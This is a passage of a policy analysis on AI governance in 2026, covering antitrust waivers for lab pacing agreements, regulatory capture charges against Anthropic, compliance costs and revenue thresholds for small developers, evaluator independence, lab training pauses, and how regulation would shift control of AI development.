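Amodei anticipated this problem and wanted a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The law firm Holland & Knight finds in *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing law on joint research only partly protects such agreements, so companies would need to involve the government and perhaps get new legislation.

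Accounts differ on how broad an antitrust exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei called for a narrow one, and that lawmakers, regulators and smaller firms worried it would strengthen the biggest companies. By October the Trump administration was calling the bid "moat-digging", and Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, described the exemption they sought as broad. The scope matters because rivals would still compete if they could only share test results and warn one another of dangerous behaviour, but might not if they could also agree on release dates.

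In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "nuanced new approaches" but would crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The department and the Federal Trade Commission were then collecting comments on possible new guidance for competitors who work together, according to the department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026).

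A law that made every laboratory wait would avoid much of the legal difficulty of a private agreement, because American companies may generally ask the government for a rule that they couldn't lawfully agree on among themselves. The law would also bind newcomers that had never joined an agreement. It would therefore be better for safety than a private agreement, and it would also be better for the incumbents if they wrote it.

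### What the rules would cost a small laboratory

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He said that audits and evaluators were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models businesses now use.

Suppose, to illustrate his point, that complying with a safety law costs any developer $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a laboratory that earns $500 million and 0.03% for one that earns $65 billion, so the smaller laboratory's cost is 130 times as high relative to its revenue. If the smaller laboratory had expected to keep 10% of its revenue as profit, compliance would take two-fifths of that profit.

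Legislators can change the result with a revenue threshold, as Illinois did in its 2026 law. Anthropic's June framework would exempt any developer that hadn't used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. Above that level, it would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. Applied to the illustration:

| Developer | Cost without a threshold | Cost with the threshold |
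|---|---|---|
| $50 million revenue, modest research | 40% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million revenue, modest research | 4% of revenue | Nothing |
| $501 million revenue | 4% of revenue | 4% of revenue |
| $65 billion revenue | 0.03% of revenue | 0.03% of revenue |

Sacks's argument does not hold for small custom models, because hardly any company that adapts a model for its own business would meet the threshold. A company that met it through research spending alone would pay at most 2% of that spending. Frontier training already costs billions, so an extra $20 million would seldom decide whether a company could attempt it.

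But a laboratory that grows just past the threshold loses money by doing so. Going from $499 million to $501 million in revenue brings in $2 million and costs $20 million. If the laboratory keeps half of its revenue after paying to run its models, it needs $40 million in extra sales to cover that cost. Some companies would put off growing, or sell themselves to a larger laboratory that was already paying it.

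A levy proportional to revenue would avoid the jump. In this example, supervising two laboratories, one earning $500 million and the other $65 billion, would cost $40 million in total. If a regulator charged both about 0.06% of revenue, the smaller would pay roughly $300,000 and the larger would pay the rest. Hassabis's proposed body would already depend on industry money, so its founders could divide the cost this way. If the largest laboratories fought such a levy while asking for strict audits, that would support Sacks's accusation.

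Delays may harm small developers more than the expense of audits does. A company with older models to sell can easily wait 30 days for a test, but a start-up with enough money for one year would spend a twelfth of it waiting. Regulators could reduce the harm by testing newcomers first or exempting models well behind the frontier.

Anthropic also proposes to review the thresholds every year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what a model can do, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. This makes sense for safety, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones people can download and alter. But the new threshold could cover developers whom the first version deliberately exempted, so Sacks's charge may become stronger with time even if it is weak today.

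Laboratories could also capture oversight through the evaluators who check them. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that's right, Accenture has a strong financial reason not to upset the company it is evaluating. Hot Air makes the broader accusation that the evaluators, funders and laboratories belong to one movement, so outside evaluators would be overseeing their friends. Both publications oppose Amodei's plan and treat personal and financial ties as proof of control. A simple remedy would be for the regulator to choose each laboratory's evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

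### What the laboratories asked for and gave up

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them, so laboratories' support for regulation doesn't refute the charge of regulatory capture. The charge depends on whether these companies asked for rules that would hurt them, and whether they gave up advantages they could have kept.

Some of Amodei's November requests would be strange for a company that wanted only protection from competitors. He asked for a regulator that could stop Anthropic from training its next model, and a waiting period that would restrict the leading companies most. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the new rules. An industry that had captured its regulator would normally want one national rule and protection from lawsuits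 for anyone who followed it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress looked less generous. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the leaked draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied to Calvin with a long list of sacrifices the company had made for safety. His November essay took a firmer line on state law than the draft had. When an essay and a bill differ, the bill is better evidence of what a company would accept,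 so the next draft Anthropic supports will be a better guide to its position than either essay.

Both companies have also held back their own work. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic disclosed a training delay to investors and later put it at six weeks or more, from November to January. It is moving more than 100 employees from improving its models to safety and alignment, and plans to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. It wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but a company that waited much longer than its rivals could lose its lead.

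Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or could check when training begins. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day for other reasons. The author still believes that some delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

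The delays are moderately good evidence that these companies will give something up for safety. They are much weaker evidence about control, because a laboratory that pauses still decides when to start again. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman warned the United Nations Security Council in September against concentrating the power of advanced AI in a few companies or countries, but a pause that OpenAI can end by itself does nothing to prevent that concentration.

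Embedded evaluators could help outsiders check such promises. But Mowshowitz says the evaluators haven't received everything "employee-like access" suggests, partly because laboratories have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that audits will constrain companies unless the law sets consequences for failing one.

### A stronger state and a wider spread of control

If Congress gave a regulator the power to block training, control would move from the laboratories to the government, though it wouldn't necessarily be shared among more people. Courts could review the regulator's decisions, and voters could remove the officials responsible, which they can't do to Amodei or Altman. But a president who appointed the head of the agency might have more influence over AI than any one laboratory has now.

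The events of 2026 give reasons both to want and to fear such a regulator. The June freeze affected two of the world's most capable models, and neither side had rules to consult. In February the government had tried to punish Anthropic for refusing to lift its limits on military use. Its threat would have been far more powerful if officials could also have blocked the company's next training run. Calvin fears that a high legal bar would let dangerous models through, but it would also protect a laboratory from a government that wanted to punish it. The details of the administrative process therefore matter as much as the regulator's power itself.

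Other measures would spread control more directly, though none would by itself stop a reckless laboratory. Disclosure rules would let outside researchers and journalists see what laboratories are doing. Liability lets people harmed by AI sue a company without first persuading a regulator. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, looked for policies that would prepare the country to slow automated AI research without building an apparatus that a small set of companies could misuse. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, recommends more public information about automated AI research, better technology for checking agreements between parties that distrust each other, and more expertise inside government.

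Letting each state go further than federal law, as Amodei proposes, would also divide authority among many governments, and fifty legislatures would be harder for a company to capture than one agency. But a laboratory that sells across the country would have to follow every state's rules. If ten states each added $2 million a year to the $20 million in the earlier example, the laboratory with $500 million in revenue would pay 8% of it, twice as much as before, while the one with $65 billion would pay 0.06%. As a result, fewer companies might be able to afford to build AI.
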